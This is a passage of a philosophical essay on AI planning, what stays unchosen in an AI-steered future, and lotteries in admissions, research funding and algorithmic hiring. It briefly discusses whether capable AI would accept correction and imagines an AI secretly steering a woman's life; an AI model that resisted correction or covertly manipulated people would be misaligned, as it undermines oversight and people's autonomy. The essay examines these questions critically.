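Neither side has settled this by experiment. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning by one center with planning by several, but its simulation fixes the recipe for every product, which leaves nothing new to discover. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, defend the planners and think Hayek's followers are wrong that advances in computing make no difference. Dapprich and Greenwood are surely right about computing and data, but Hayek's followers still have the stronger argument about wants that don't exist yet. That argument supports letting many people try things more than it supports any particular system of ownership.

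### A city with a very good planner

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates Hayek's diagnosis, that knowledge is too scattered and changes too fast for anyone to centralize, from his claim that society should therefore leave decisions to the people on the spot. If the diagnosis stopped being true, the claim would lose its main support. Sandel's argument doesn't depend on limits to knowledge. He objects to the wish for mastery, which a planner who never made a mistake could have as strongly as one who made many. Hayek also wanted people to see, as he wrote in 1988, "how little they really know about what they imagine they can design". This resembles Sandel's humility, but planners would only need to be accurate about their own ignorance to satisfy Hayek.

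Suppose a city of half a million people lets a very capable AI system manage its traffic and allocate its housing and school places. Traffic is the easiest of the three, because sensors can count the cars and most people agree that shorter trips are better. But the system can't tell that one driver is rushing to a hospital while another is out buying milk, unless it asks them or charges them to use the road.

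Schools are harder to plan, but real cities already assign places centrally. In 2005 Boston adopted a procedure in which families rank the schools they want and can't gain by ranking them dishonestly. A computer assigns the places using the knowledge families supply. Housing is the hardest to plan, because a couple may ask for a garden and then fall in love with a top-floor flat, and nobody may think of living in the old tram depot until somebody tries it.

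Hayek's argument therefore gives the city more reason to leave housing alone than to leave traffic alone. But suppose the system turns out to be good at housing too. After two years the average commute is ten minutes shorter, and nearly everyone prefers their new flat to their old one. Hayek's argument from ignorance now gives residents no reason to switch the system off. In the 1945 essay, he also mentions another benefit of the existing order, "the extent to which the individual can choose his pursuits". Residents who value that choice for its own sake could still object, but they would need an argument about freedom, which Hayek doesn't develop in the essay.

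Sandel could still object, but it isn't clear whom he would accuse. The residents control less than they used to, so he could hardly accuse them of hyperagency. He might accuse the officials who commissioned the system, if they have come to think of the city as material for their plans. Yet his argument doesn't support the unplanned city either. In a housing market, rich parents buy homes near the best schools, and some of them are as controlling as any planner. A system that sent rich and poor children to the same schools might do more for solidarity. Sandel's objection, unlike Hayek's, still applies if the planner succeeds, but it doesn't settle whether the residents should go back to a market.

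### Who answers for the plan

Neither argument asks who controls the system. Two essays published in 2026 raise political objections that would apply even if the planner knew everything.

*AI and democracy* is an essay on "the right to resist optimization" by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Tang argues that the main threat came before chatbots, when online platforms learned to rank people's attention and users adapted by "becoming easier to score". Tang says the danger now is that institutions "will reward us for talking like machines". Tang isn't against AI, and used a language model to prepare for a conversation with a Japanese thinker whose newest work had no translation Tang could read, but no longer needed it once they were talking. Tang wants to protect abilities that no benchmark fully captures, such as interpreting people who differ from us, keeping commitments and holding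 power answerable.

This suggests that the knowledge problem could seem to go away without being solved. Suppose the city's system gives the best school places to children who score well on a test of curiosity. Parents will soon coach their children to look curious. The predictions may even improve, because coached children are more alike, but the system will have less information about what each child cares about. Big Medium, a design company that discussed the essay, describes something similar in American schools, where classes read excerpts instead of whole books because standardized tests use short passages. A right to resist optimization could let families refuse the test, but to be of much use it would also have to give those who refuse a fair chance at a place.

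The economist Roger Myerson, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for work on how institutions can get people to reveal what they know, is more worried about power in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides workers into networkers, who could work from home during the pandemic, and caretakers, who had to work in person. Motors replaced muscles, but the telegraph and its successors made human brains more useful, and large organizations came to need millions of educated people to handle information. Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can do the networkers' work, so it could lead to larger organizations that fewer people direct. He warns that this could undermine vital political institutions unless we reinforce their local foundations. He also suggests taxing AI to subsidize education.

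In the city, the housing office might shrink from 400 people to ten. The 400 were slow and sometimes wrong, but a mayor who wanted to move opponents to the worst flats would have needed many of them to cooperate, and some would have refused or told a journalist. It is easier to choose ten people for their loyalty. Better knowledge increases the danger, because a mayor with a perfect system could find every opponent. Goldfarb's point that AI also strengthens individuals is somewhat reassuring, but the office would still decide where tenants live, even if they had capable AI assistants.

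### Slums, monopolies and epidemics

Defenders of planning can reply that spontaneous orders are often terrible. Slums form without a plan when families come to a city for work and build where land is cheap, and no single household can afford to lay the drains. In 1971 Thomas Schelling, the economist behind the example of the union leader, showed that a neighborhood can become sharply segregated even if everyone in it would be content with a mixed one. Each family moves only when it has too few neighbors like itself, but every move changes the balance for the families around it.

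Epidemics also spread through many separate actions that nobody coordinates. A man who takes the bus to work with a fever keeps his day's pay but doesn't bear the harm to the passengers he infects. Hayek's price signals can't help here, because no price reflects that harm. Even firm critics of central planning allow for such harms. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) explains that, in their view, governments can reduce pollution, build infrastructure and redistribute income to the poor, but can't plan every price and product.

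Monopoly is a harder case for anyone who hopes markets will keep power dispersed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This was the unplanned result of thousands of separate decisions to open a store, buy a rival or shop somewhere cheaper. If AI makes central control more profitable, as they predict, competition alone could produce the large organizations run by a few people that Myerson fears.

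The reply refutes the idea that an order is good because nobody designed it, but Hayek never claimed that. It doesn't refute Tang or Myerson, because neither defends the market. A city can plan its drains and charge for its busiest roads while residents keep the power to vote out the council, appeal a school placement to a person and refuse to be scored. Residents would need these protections just as much if one company owned most of the flats.

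The city also has a reason not to hand everything over at once. An entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own money, but as Cosmos Institute points out, a society that dismantles its price system can't undo the decision. The city could leave a third of its flats on an ordinary rental market. Rents there would show the planner what people will pay for a garden or a short commute, and a resident who disliked her assigned flat could look there for another.

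## What would remain unchosen in a future arranged by AI

A city that lets an AI allocate its flats can keep a rental market for anyone who dislikes the result. Suppose instead that an AI steers a whole civilization for centuries, by a standard of the good that nearly everyone would accept on reflection, and does it well enough that Hayek's doubts about what a planner can know no longer apply. Long before Marta is born there, the AI has influenced whether her grandparents met, which diseases disappeared and how many schools her town has. She chose none of this, so her life contains about as much that is unbidden as ours do, but an agent, the AI, chose most of it.

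In Marta's world, the AI plays the role that God plays in Kahane's argument about the unbidden, at least as far as its power reaches. A few things would be unbidden even for the AI, such as the laws of physics and everything that happened before it existed.

### An AI in the place of providence

Believers in providence hold that God arranges events for the good, often in ways that people can't follow. Marta could trust an AI's plan in a similar way, as the Moravians trusted God's when they drew lots. If her train is late and she meets her future husband on the platform, she may suspect that the AI arranged the delay, and she might be able to check.

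Kahane raises an awkward question for religious critics of enhancement. Most theists believe that people have their talents because God willed it, which implies that God selects our genes. If selecting a child's genes is a vice, does God have that vice too? Anyone who would accept such choices from God but not from an AI has to identify a difference between them.

One difference is that ordinary human beings made the AI. Unlike God, they were Marta's peers in the sense that mattered to Habermas. If they set the standard the AI follows, they decided much of Marta's life without asking her. She could complain about them as Nora complains about her parents, though the makers had no plan for her in particular.

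The AI can also make mistakes. A believer who sees a child suffer can say that God must have a reason beyond our understanding. Marta shouldn't assume the same of the AI, because a terrible outcome is some evidence that it miscalculated or that its makers gave it the wrong standard. She can trust it as she would trust a surgeon with an excellent record, but that trust should weaken when patients die.

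Finally, people can tell the AI to hold back, if they built it to comply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes research on AI systems that accept correction, keep their side effects small or pursue their goals less intensely. He adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, has more or less given up on this research. Yudkowsky doubts that a very capable mind would naturally stay so restrained. If he is right, the AI may never differ from God in this way.

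An AI that held back would need something like a theodicy, an explanation of why a good God allows evil. In *Fun Theory*, a collection of essays, Yudkowsky asks what a really good future would be like, and offers his answer partly as a reply to theodicy. If we can describe the world that a kind and powerful designer would have made, and it looks nothing like ours, it becomes harder to believe that ours had such a designer. But Marta could use the same description against an AI that had the power to prevent some misery and didn't.

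### Help that leaves nothing to do

Yudkowsky wants a good future to leave people room to live by their own strength. His *Free to Optimize* starts from the rule that judges should follow earlier decisions. He used to think this was mere respect for the past, until he learned that it lets people predict the law and plan around it. "The purpose of law is not to make the world perfect", he writes, but to give people a stable setting in which to improve their own futures.

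Yudkowsky's main example is about money. An AI forecasts that a woman left to herself will make $999,750. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves. Yudkowsky prefers the view that she earned none of the money in the sense that matters to the view that she earned 99.975% of it. If she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million. He accepts the odd consequence that an AI would interfere less by giving her $1,000,000 at the start, because every dollar she then earned would add to her total.

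The table adds a third policy, a guarantee of only $20,000, and shows what she would end up with.

| What she earns | Topped up to $1,000,000 | Flat gift of $1,000,000 | Topped up to $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,010,000 | $20,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |

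When the AI tops her up to a million dollars, her work doesn't change the total. With the flat gift, her work always adds to the total, and with the low guarantee of $20,000, it does so once she earns more than that.

Yudkowsky thinks she is no longer steering if the AI chose the flat gift because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750, even though the gift and her work are the same. This seems to make her freedom depend on the details of the AI's reasoning. A commenter suggested a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. If it would have adjusted the gift to reach the same total, she did not control the total.

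Yudkowsky thinks she can have reason to care even if she has the money, because people can want to steer their lives and not merely feel that they do, just as they can want a real lover and not a convincing puppet. He doesn't apply this to everything. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind whether he or an AI found the cure.

*Amputation of Destiny* applies the idea to the Culture, the rich and mostly happy society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Vast artificial minds run the Culture, and its people do good works that the minds could do faster. Yudkowsky compares the minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children who are supposed to be the heroes contribute little. He would keep such minds out of ordinary people's way and let people grow more intelligent at a pace that suits them.

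Two readers raised good objections. One thought that the Culture's people do need the minds, because without them someone hungry for power would wreck their society. The other pointed out that if people can grow into such minds, someone will insist on going first, and everyone else will live under the power of a former neighbor. Both objections suggest that a world without an Aslan still needs rules, and something strong enough to enforce them.

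### Surprises that someone else is keeping

Marta might also prefer not to know some things about her future. *Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*, Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, grew out of a complaint about a computer game that showed players every ability they could ever acquire. He asked readers to imagine a world where older people refuse to discuss certain aspects of growing up, and thought he would be more eager to go on living there. In *31 Laws of Fun* he turned this into the rule that people shouldn't know exactly which improvements are coming but should have reason to look forward to them.

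Many readers disliked that world. Several who designed games said that players who must choose abilities without knowing where they lead later regret their choices. One reader wrote that if he didn't know his future, "somebody else is in control of my life", or else nobody was. Another called it "ersatz fun" to withhold something just so people can enjoy receiving it later, since life contains plenty that nobody can tell us in advance.

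These readers are right about any secret that affects a decision. If the AI knows that Marta would hate being a surgeon, it would be cruel to let her find out only after ten years of training. They are less convincing about surprises that don't affect any decision. Few people want to know about their own surprise party, and they don't mind that their friends planned it.

### A world in which almost anything can be set

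In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if the arrival of machine intelligence went well. Nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose, and human nature would become "entirely malleable". In a review, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom worries less about people losing jobs, which hobbies and friendship could largely replace, than about hobbies losing their point. Tiny robots could exercise Marta's muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up able to play the piano. Chace adds that even parenting might become pointless if robots made better parents.

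In Bostrom's world, Marta could reset her temper, her tastes and her dislike of mornings. This would take away something the steering AI had left in place, because so far these traits have been unbidden for her, whoever arranged them. But what Hauskeller said about talent is also true of preferences. To decide how to reset some of hers, she would have to rely on others she hadn't chosen.

Bostrom is fairly optimistic about such lives. According to Hammerton, Bostrom thinks pleasure and intense experiences of beauty could make up for a loss of meaning, and that an AI could set people engaging challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in this world couldn't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to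 weigh one kind of good against another, so we can't tell whether the pleasure makes up for the loss.

Artificial purpose works well enough for a crossword, but it becomes unpleasant when the stakes are real. Suppose the AI leaves a swimmer struggling so that Marta can save him. Leaving him in danger for that reason would be disgraceful, even though Marta would be brave to rescue him. If he was never in danger, Marta would only believe that she had saved him.

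Bostrom has a better suggestion, the "gift of purpose", a phrase of his that Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* also uses. A friend can ask for something that only Marta can provide. If he wants her to sing at his wedding, a machine with a finer voice is no substitute. The request is also unbidden, because it comes from his will and not hers. But it has to be sincere, since she might feel foolish if she learned that he had asked only to give her something to do.

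### Being moved by the snow

Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist, would expect life in Bostrom's world to feel dead. His short book *The Uncontrollability of the World* (German 2018, English 2020) opens with snow, which falls without anyone ordering it and melts if we try to hold it. A snow cannon can cover a ski slope, but it can't give a child the feeling of waking up to a white street.

Rosa calls this kind of experience resonance. Something reaches us, we respond, and it changes us slightly. He argues nobody can make this happen at will. A woman may buy the best seat for her favorite symphony and sit through it unmoved. Modern societies nevertheless try to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and Rosa thinks the more they succeed, the less the world can move us. He doesn't want everything to be beyond our control, since we can't respond to what we can't reach at all.

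The symphony example helps him less than it seems to. The woman can't control her own response, but the orchestra controls nearly every note, and on other nights she weeps. A theater director also plans the scene that makes the audience cry. A reader who disagreed with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias said that surprise had little to do with the films they enjoyed watching again and again. So Marta could still be moved by a snowfall over her town even if she knew the AI had arranged it.

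Rosa's argument is much stronger against controlling the response itself. If Marta could set her brain to feel wonder at eight o'clock, she would feel it whether she was looking at snow or a blank wall. People could therefore remain open to being moved even in a heavily planned future, as long as neither they nor the AI fixed how they would feel.

Rosa also has to account for illness. A child's leukemia is as uncontrollable as snow, and nobody wants more of it. He can fairly answer that he never claimed everything uncontrollable is good, only that resonance requires some lack of control. But that answer gives us no reason to leave leukemia uncured.

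### Letting others be

Carlsmith asks why anyone would want to control the future so thoroughly in the first place. In *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a series of essays from 2024, he traces the wish to an outlook he calls deep atheism. It runs roughly like this:

1. There is no God underneath nature, so we can't trust nature to produce good results.
2. Intelligent minds don't come to share the same values as they get smarter, so we can't trust intelligence either.
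3. Competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness.
4. Most ways of arranging matter are neither good nor bad, just worthless.
5. So anyone who wants a good future should try to control it.

Carlsmith finds much of this plausible, but he points out that it applies between people as well as between people and machines. Your mother's values differ slightly from yours. If small differences grow large when someone pursues a goal with enormous power, you and your mother should fear each other's perfect futures almost as much as a robot's.

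Carlsmith contrasts this with an attitude he calls "green", after the color of nature in the card game Magic: The Gathering. People with this attitude care about what already exists and are slow to remake it. His example is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who could turn the rain aside but lets it fall on him.

Yudkowsky attacked the attitude that the natural order should be preserved in a short story. A wizard warns the hero that the Lord of Dark will destroy the balance of nature, but the Lord of Dark replies, "There is no Equilibrium!" He says wizards talk about balance only when they can't be bothered to help people who are starving or dying of plague. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom jokes similarly about advanced visitors to Earth who insist on preserving its natural splendor, including the psychopaths who prey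 on everybody else.

This is the most serious objection to restraint, and Carlsmith largely accepts it. He thinks that admirers of nature often expect too little of the future and struggle to explain why curing cancer is fine if curing death is not. But he also notes that the story ends with the hero killing the wizard because the Lord of Dark asks him to, then letting the Lord of Dark take unlimited power because his intentions are good. Plague is a reason to find a cure, but it doesn't follow that one person should control everything.

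Carlsmith looks for a middle way in ordinary tolerance. He imagines neighbors who are kind and obey the law but spend all their money on paperclips, which they stack in the backyard. Their money would do more good elsewhere, but decent people leave them alone. If one of them tortured a child in that backyard, though, decent people would break down the fence. On this view, a powerful agent may cross other people's boundaries to stop serious harm, but not to improve how they spend their money.

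*The Case for Trying to Make Good Futures Better* suggests that this tolerance would probably mean missing most of the good the future could contain, because only a small fraction of possible futures are close to the best, no society so far has come near it, and a future that nobody steers is unlikely to. That may be true, but the paperclip collectors could complain if somebody took away their paperclips, while nobody exists who could complain that the metal was never put to better use. This reply won't convince people who think that welfare matters equally wherever it occurs.

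### Leaving the goal open

Marta's AI follows a good standard, but her civilization might be wrong about that for a long time. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) describes how German foresters in the eighteenth century began planting trees at exact intervals to get more timber. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. But the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and the animals and insects that lived in it. The soil became poorer, storms and disease did more damage, and people noticed the full harm only after several generations.

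A capable AI could learn to count mushrooms as well as timber, so the forest alone doesn't show that optimizing is a mistake. Schmer-Galunder's example of the Balinese cockfight is more interesting. Men there would bet large sums at even odds on a bird that was plainly going to lose, because the bet showed loyalty and saved face. An AI that steered them toward better bets would have defeated the purpose of betting. An AI that understood them could avoid this, but only by leaving the bets alone. "Protecting what resists optimization" is one of the three changes proposed in the paper.

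In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, worry about the opposite mistake. They argue that most safety work only keeps AI away from harm, which leaves a wide range of behavior that is "not-unsafe" but does little good. They want AI that actively helps people flourish, but they see how easily this could become paternalism, so they propose that users and communities choose the goals. An AI may guide Marta toward her own long-term aims if she has authorized it, but nobody should define those aims for her.

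This is sensible advice for someone choosing an AI coach today, but it is harder to apply to a civilization. Marta's consent means less if the AI has shaped her family's tastes for three generations. Communities will also choose conflicting goals, and somebody has to settle the conflicts. The most natural way is to limit what each community may do to the others and to its own members, which brings us back to Carlsmith's fences.

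### One misfortune under two designs

Marta is thirty and wants to open a restaurant. An AI could work out that the restaurant has a 90% chance of failing within two years, in which case she will lose her savings and be miserable for a long time.

A woman wants to open a restaurant that has a one in ten chance of succeeding. An AI that optimizes outcomes prevents this without forcing her to do anything. It arranges for the landlord to get a better offer and for an old friend to call her about a job that she turns out to love. Her life goes better by any reasonable measure, but she never finds out why, and she loses the chance that the restaurant would have succeeded.

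An AI that only sets limits enforces a few rules that everyone knows, for example that nobody may lose their home, go without medical care or fall into another person's power. It leaves everything else to people and chance. When Marta's restaurant fails, she keeps her flat but has two bad years. She may learn from them and later open a better restaurant, but other people will learn only that they cooked less well than they thought, and the limits have to be defensible to them too.

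Yudkowsky would probably prefer the second AI. He suggests that the best help may be a world with improved rules that people can understand and use, but without "meddling gods". Gravity works the same way for everyone, so instead of praying to it to spare their airplanes, people learn how it works and build better ones. One reader doubted that such rules could be so simple. Deciding whether someone has fallen into another person's power takes judgment, and people who depend on an AI's judgment may feel they are living with a god after all.

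Suppose Marta gets meningitis instead of losing a restaurant. Her choices didn't cause it, so an AI would not be respecting them by letting her fall ill. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to allow it, and in *Amputation of Destiny* he says that people who need rescuing should be rescued as fast as possible. An AI that sets limits could therefore abolish most disease. The remaining suffering would come mainly from what people do to themselves and to one another, including failed businesses, broken marriages and a good deal of loneliness.

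That is still a lot of misery, and some of it falls on people who had no say, like Marta's eight-year-old son, who lives through the two bad years too. The AI could add a rule to protect children from their parents' failures, but then it would have to intervene in Marta's life after all. The $20,000 and million-dollar guarantees in the table are the same policy with different amounts, and there is no obvious amount at which an AI should stop. It could raise the guarantee a little at a time, each time to prevent some real hardship, until people's own efforts no longer mattered.

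Holding back is also harder for an AI that can see what will happen. If the father whose children played dice could foresee every throw and stop any he disliked, letting a throw happen would be much closer to choosing the winner. Similarly, an AI that forecast Marta's whole life and then let it unfold would have accepted her particular failure. It could avoid this by basing its rules on how lives usually go, without looking at hers, or by leaving some matters to a lottery it couldn't predict. Yudkowsky allows that less detailed prediction makes a difference. But an AI that doesn't look will miss some harm it could have prevented. That seems acceptable when a restaurant might fail, but not when someone might drown.

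The AI could also tell Marta that she has a 90% chance of failing and let her decide whether to sign the lease. She could weigh the forecast and argue with it, as Habermas would want, and she would keep her one chance in ten. If she failed, she would have to live with having ignored the warning, as Ana might have. Marta could decide in advance whether to hear such forecasts at all, but her son, who can't make that decision for her, will have to live with the result.

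## Keeping chance on purpose through lotteries

An AI that left part of Marta's life to a draw it couldn't predict would be following an old practice of leaving to chance what people could have decided themselves. The Athenians filled public offices by lot so that nobody could gain one by bribery, and the Venetians used lots in electing their doge to limit the influence of rich clans. In the eighteenth century, the University of Basel drew its professors by lot from lists of three candidates, which let strong candidates apply without fear of losing face. These examples come from *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), published by DORA, a group that promotes better ways of assessing research.

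### What a draw can do that a choice can't

The British philosopher John Broome thinks that lotteries can treat people fairly when there isn't enough to go around. On his account, a person has a claim to something if others owe it to her, not merely if it would be useful to her. Suppose two patients have waited equally long for a kidney and would benefit equally. If a doctor simply picks one, the other's equally strong claim counts for nothing. A lottery gives each a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

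Fairness in this sense depends only on how much each person gets compared with the others. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as writing that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if that is "none at all". So throwing the kidney away would also be fair. The reason to use it is that it can save one of the patients, and a lottery is the fairest way to choose which one.

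In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, the political theorist Peter Stone argues that every case for a lottery depends on its "sanitizing effect". A draw doesn't use reasons, so neither bad reasons, such as bribes and prejudice, nor good ones can influence it. Drawing lots therefore makes sense only when no good reasons remain for choosing one option over another, or when bad reasons would probably do more harm than good ones could prevent.

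The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster is more interested in decisions that reason can't settle. In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) discusses child custody as one example. If both parents are fit, a court may spend a year trying to find out which is slightly better, while the parents attack each other and the child suffers. A coin toss could be better for the child than the right answer a year later. Elster told Guénard and Landemore (2008), in *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, that he had gradually moved from theories of rational choice toward drawing lots where deliberation is plainly impossible.

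Each argument supports a different part of Sandel's case. Broome's supports solidarity, because the winner knows that someone with an equal claim went without. Stone's supports humility, because the winner can't point to a reason why she won and someone else lost. In Elster's, chance lightens the burden of responsibility, because a judge who decides custody by tossing a coin doesn't have to live with having picked the wrong parent. She is still responsible for using the coin, though, and if one parent was violent and she never looked into it, she can't blame chance for the result.

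### Drawing students

In *The Tyranny of Merit*, Sandel proposes a lottery for elite colleges. More than 40,000 people apply each year for about 2,000 places at Harvard or Stanford, and he thinks most of them could do the work. Admissions officers would turn away those who couldn't and choose the class from the rest by lot. If 25,000 applicants qualified, each would have an 8% chance of getting in.

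Sandel hopes the lottery would make winners humbler and spare losers some humiliation. It would also take some pressure off teenagers, since a qualified applicant would gain nothing from another extracurricular activity.

Rich parents could still pay for whatever their children needed to qualify, so the lottery alone wouldn't make the pool fairer. It might not make the winners humble either. Twenty years later, an employer will see "Harvard" on a résumé but not the 8% chance of admission, and the graduate may have forgotten it too. No elite American university has tried the idea, but for decades Dutch medical schools chose many of their students through a lottery that gave better odds to applicants with higher grades.

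### Drawing research grants

Research funders have tested lotteries more thoroughly than colleges have. According to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), the Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government agency to use one. Most are partial lotteries, in which reviewers take the clearly good and clearly bad applications out of the draw, or only the bad ones, and the funder picks at random from the rest.

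In 2022, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of using a lottery to award grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application for quality, and the roughly 60% that pass enter a draw for funding. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If the usual 60% passed, a qualified applicant had about one chance in three.

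The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70% after the lottery began. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%, but they also submitted 19% of applications, up from 13%, so most of the change came from who applied rather than the draw. The draw seemed to matter more in the interim figures published earlier in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), where ethnic minority researchers as a whole went from 25% of applicants to 35%, and from 19% of winners to 34%. Both sets of figures compare different years, so something else may also have changed. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it can't yet tell how the research turned out.

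The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has better evidence about quality. From 2017, its jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round of a program for risky research. The foundation then drew the same number by lot from all the proposals fit for funding, including the jury's favorites. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and that the two groups produced similar numbers of patents. Including the favorites in the draw would have made the groups more alike, and publications are a crude measure of bold research. Still, the jury's ranking of proposals it had already found good enough seems to have added little.

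These lotteries make failure easier to bear. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that unlucky applicants could tell their universities they had passed the quality test and only missed out in the draw. Winning by lot doesn't seem to embarrass anyone either. Gerhard Fischerauer, an engineer with a Volkswagen grant, said he had never heard anyone at his university speak of a colleague as having "only had the luck of the draw". That is good for the funder, but if everyone treats a drawn grant like any other prize, winners may not become humbler in the way Sandel hopes.

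One German foundation holds a lottery before anyone reviews the proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied its 2024 round, in which 6,033 people sent in an outline of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals and funded 152. Applicants and their collaborators said that a full proposal took them about 72 hours altogether, work that the people who weren't drawn avoided. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million and that inviting full proposals from everyone would have cost €13.1 million. Women received 47% of the awards, up from 38% in 2022, when the foundation considered applications in the order they arrived.

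About half the applicants preferred this system, but only 35% thought it fairer than ordinary review. Broome's theory explains why. The best proposal had the same chance as the worst, about one in twelve, although its author presumably had a stronger claim. The savings may still be worth that unfairness.

### Citizens, and a whole society

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to make recommendations on a public question. In 2016, Ireland recruited 99 citizens at random, matched to the population by age, sex and region. They met on weekends, heard from experts and recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion. Two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. No member owed a seat to a party or a donor, which was the Athenians' reason for using lots. However, people could decline the invitation, so the assembly consisted of those willing to give up their weekends.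 The organizers also chose which experts the members heard.

The British political theorist Barbara Goodwin went much further in *Justice by Lottery* (1992). She imagined a society called Aleatoria that hands out jobs, homes and incomes by lot and repeats the draw every few years. Repeating the draw gives more people a turn at the best jobs. If one job in ten were excellent and people drew once, at birth, 90% of them would never have an excellent job. If they drew every five years from the age of 20 to 70, they would have ten chances, and about 35% (0.9¹⁰) would never get one.

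Goodwin's society would do more for solidarity than any of the smaller lotteries. A woman with an excellent job has good reason to care how her city treats kitchen porters if she might become one three years from now. Genetic tests threaten insurance pools because people can use them to learn their own risks, but no test could predict what she will draw in the next lottery.

The drawbacks are just as clear. Nobody wants a surgeon picked by lot from the whole population, so skilled jobs would need separate draws among trained people, and someone would have to decide who gets the training. A tenant who expects to move in three years has little reason to plant an apple tree. Habermas might add that it is hard to shape your own life if a draw upends it every five years. Aleatoria is most attractive for sharing things that need little preparation and are easy to give up, such as a summer flat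 by the sea.

### Ten employers and one model

Employers used to add a good deal of chance to hiring without meaning to. One manager disliked long résumés and another favored applicants who made her laugh, so someone rejected by one could try the other. If both use the same software, the applicant may get the same answer from each. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites a report that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies use the same hiring vendor, HireVue, though the companies may customize its models.

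Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the share of applicants whom all ten reject is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about one in a thousand. If all ten use one model with one cut-off, it is one in two. Each employer invites just as many people in both cases, and the average applicant gets five invitations. But with one model, half of them get ten and the other half get none.

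Real employers were never fully independent, since they agree about some applicants for good reasons and about others because they share a prejudice. But a shared model can also spread a mistake that used to affect one firm. Jain and colleagues draw on earlier work by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman argue that an employer who rejects someone for a silly reason, such as the color of her shoelaces, doesn't wrong her just by being arbitrary, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. She is wronged when every employer applies the same silly reason, because then she can't find work anywhere. Even a sensible reason may not justify shutting someone out of a whole line of work, so Creel and Hellman would rather make hiring decisions less uniform than look for each arbitrary rule.

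The employers may lose too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that an algorithm more accurate than any firm's own staff can lead to worse hiring overall. A simple case shows how. Two firms each want one person from a pool of a hundred, only one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's staff rank her first 60% of the time, independently of the other's. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks her first 80% of the time. When either the staff or the algorithm gets it wrong, she ends up far down the list. The firms hire in random order. Here is one firm's chance of getting her:

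| | Other firm relies on its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm relies on its staff | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then hires the candidate 40% of the time, compared with 42% if both used human readers, and she goes unhired 20% of the time instead of 16%. If the algorithm overlooks her, both firms do, whereas a second human reader might have noticed her.

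This doesn't happen with every algorithm. One that found her 90% of the time would beat the two staffs even if both firms used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies a different model of a hiring market, concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Concern for the people whom everyone rejects is therefore a stronger argument for randomness than the quality of hiring.

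### What a weighted lottery costs

An ordinary lottery doesn't use the model's predictions. Broome suggests giving people with stronger claims better odds. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 49% chance, he thinks it would be unfair to give the second patient no chance of getting it.

Suppose the model sorts 1,000 applicants into four equal groups, in which 65%, 55%, 45% and 35% would do the job well. Each of the ten employers invites 500 people. In a full weighted lottery, each applicant's chance of an invitation equals her group's percentage. In a partial one, the employer invites the whole top group, rejects the whole bottom group, and gives applicants in the two middle groups chances of 55% and 45%.

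| Method all ten employers use | Applicants whom all ten reject | Share of those invited who would do well |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top half | 500 | 60% |
| Partial weighted lottery | 251 | 58% |
| Full weighted lottery | 4 | 52.5% |
| Toss a coin for each applicant | 1 | 50% |

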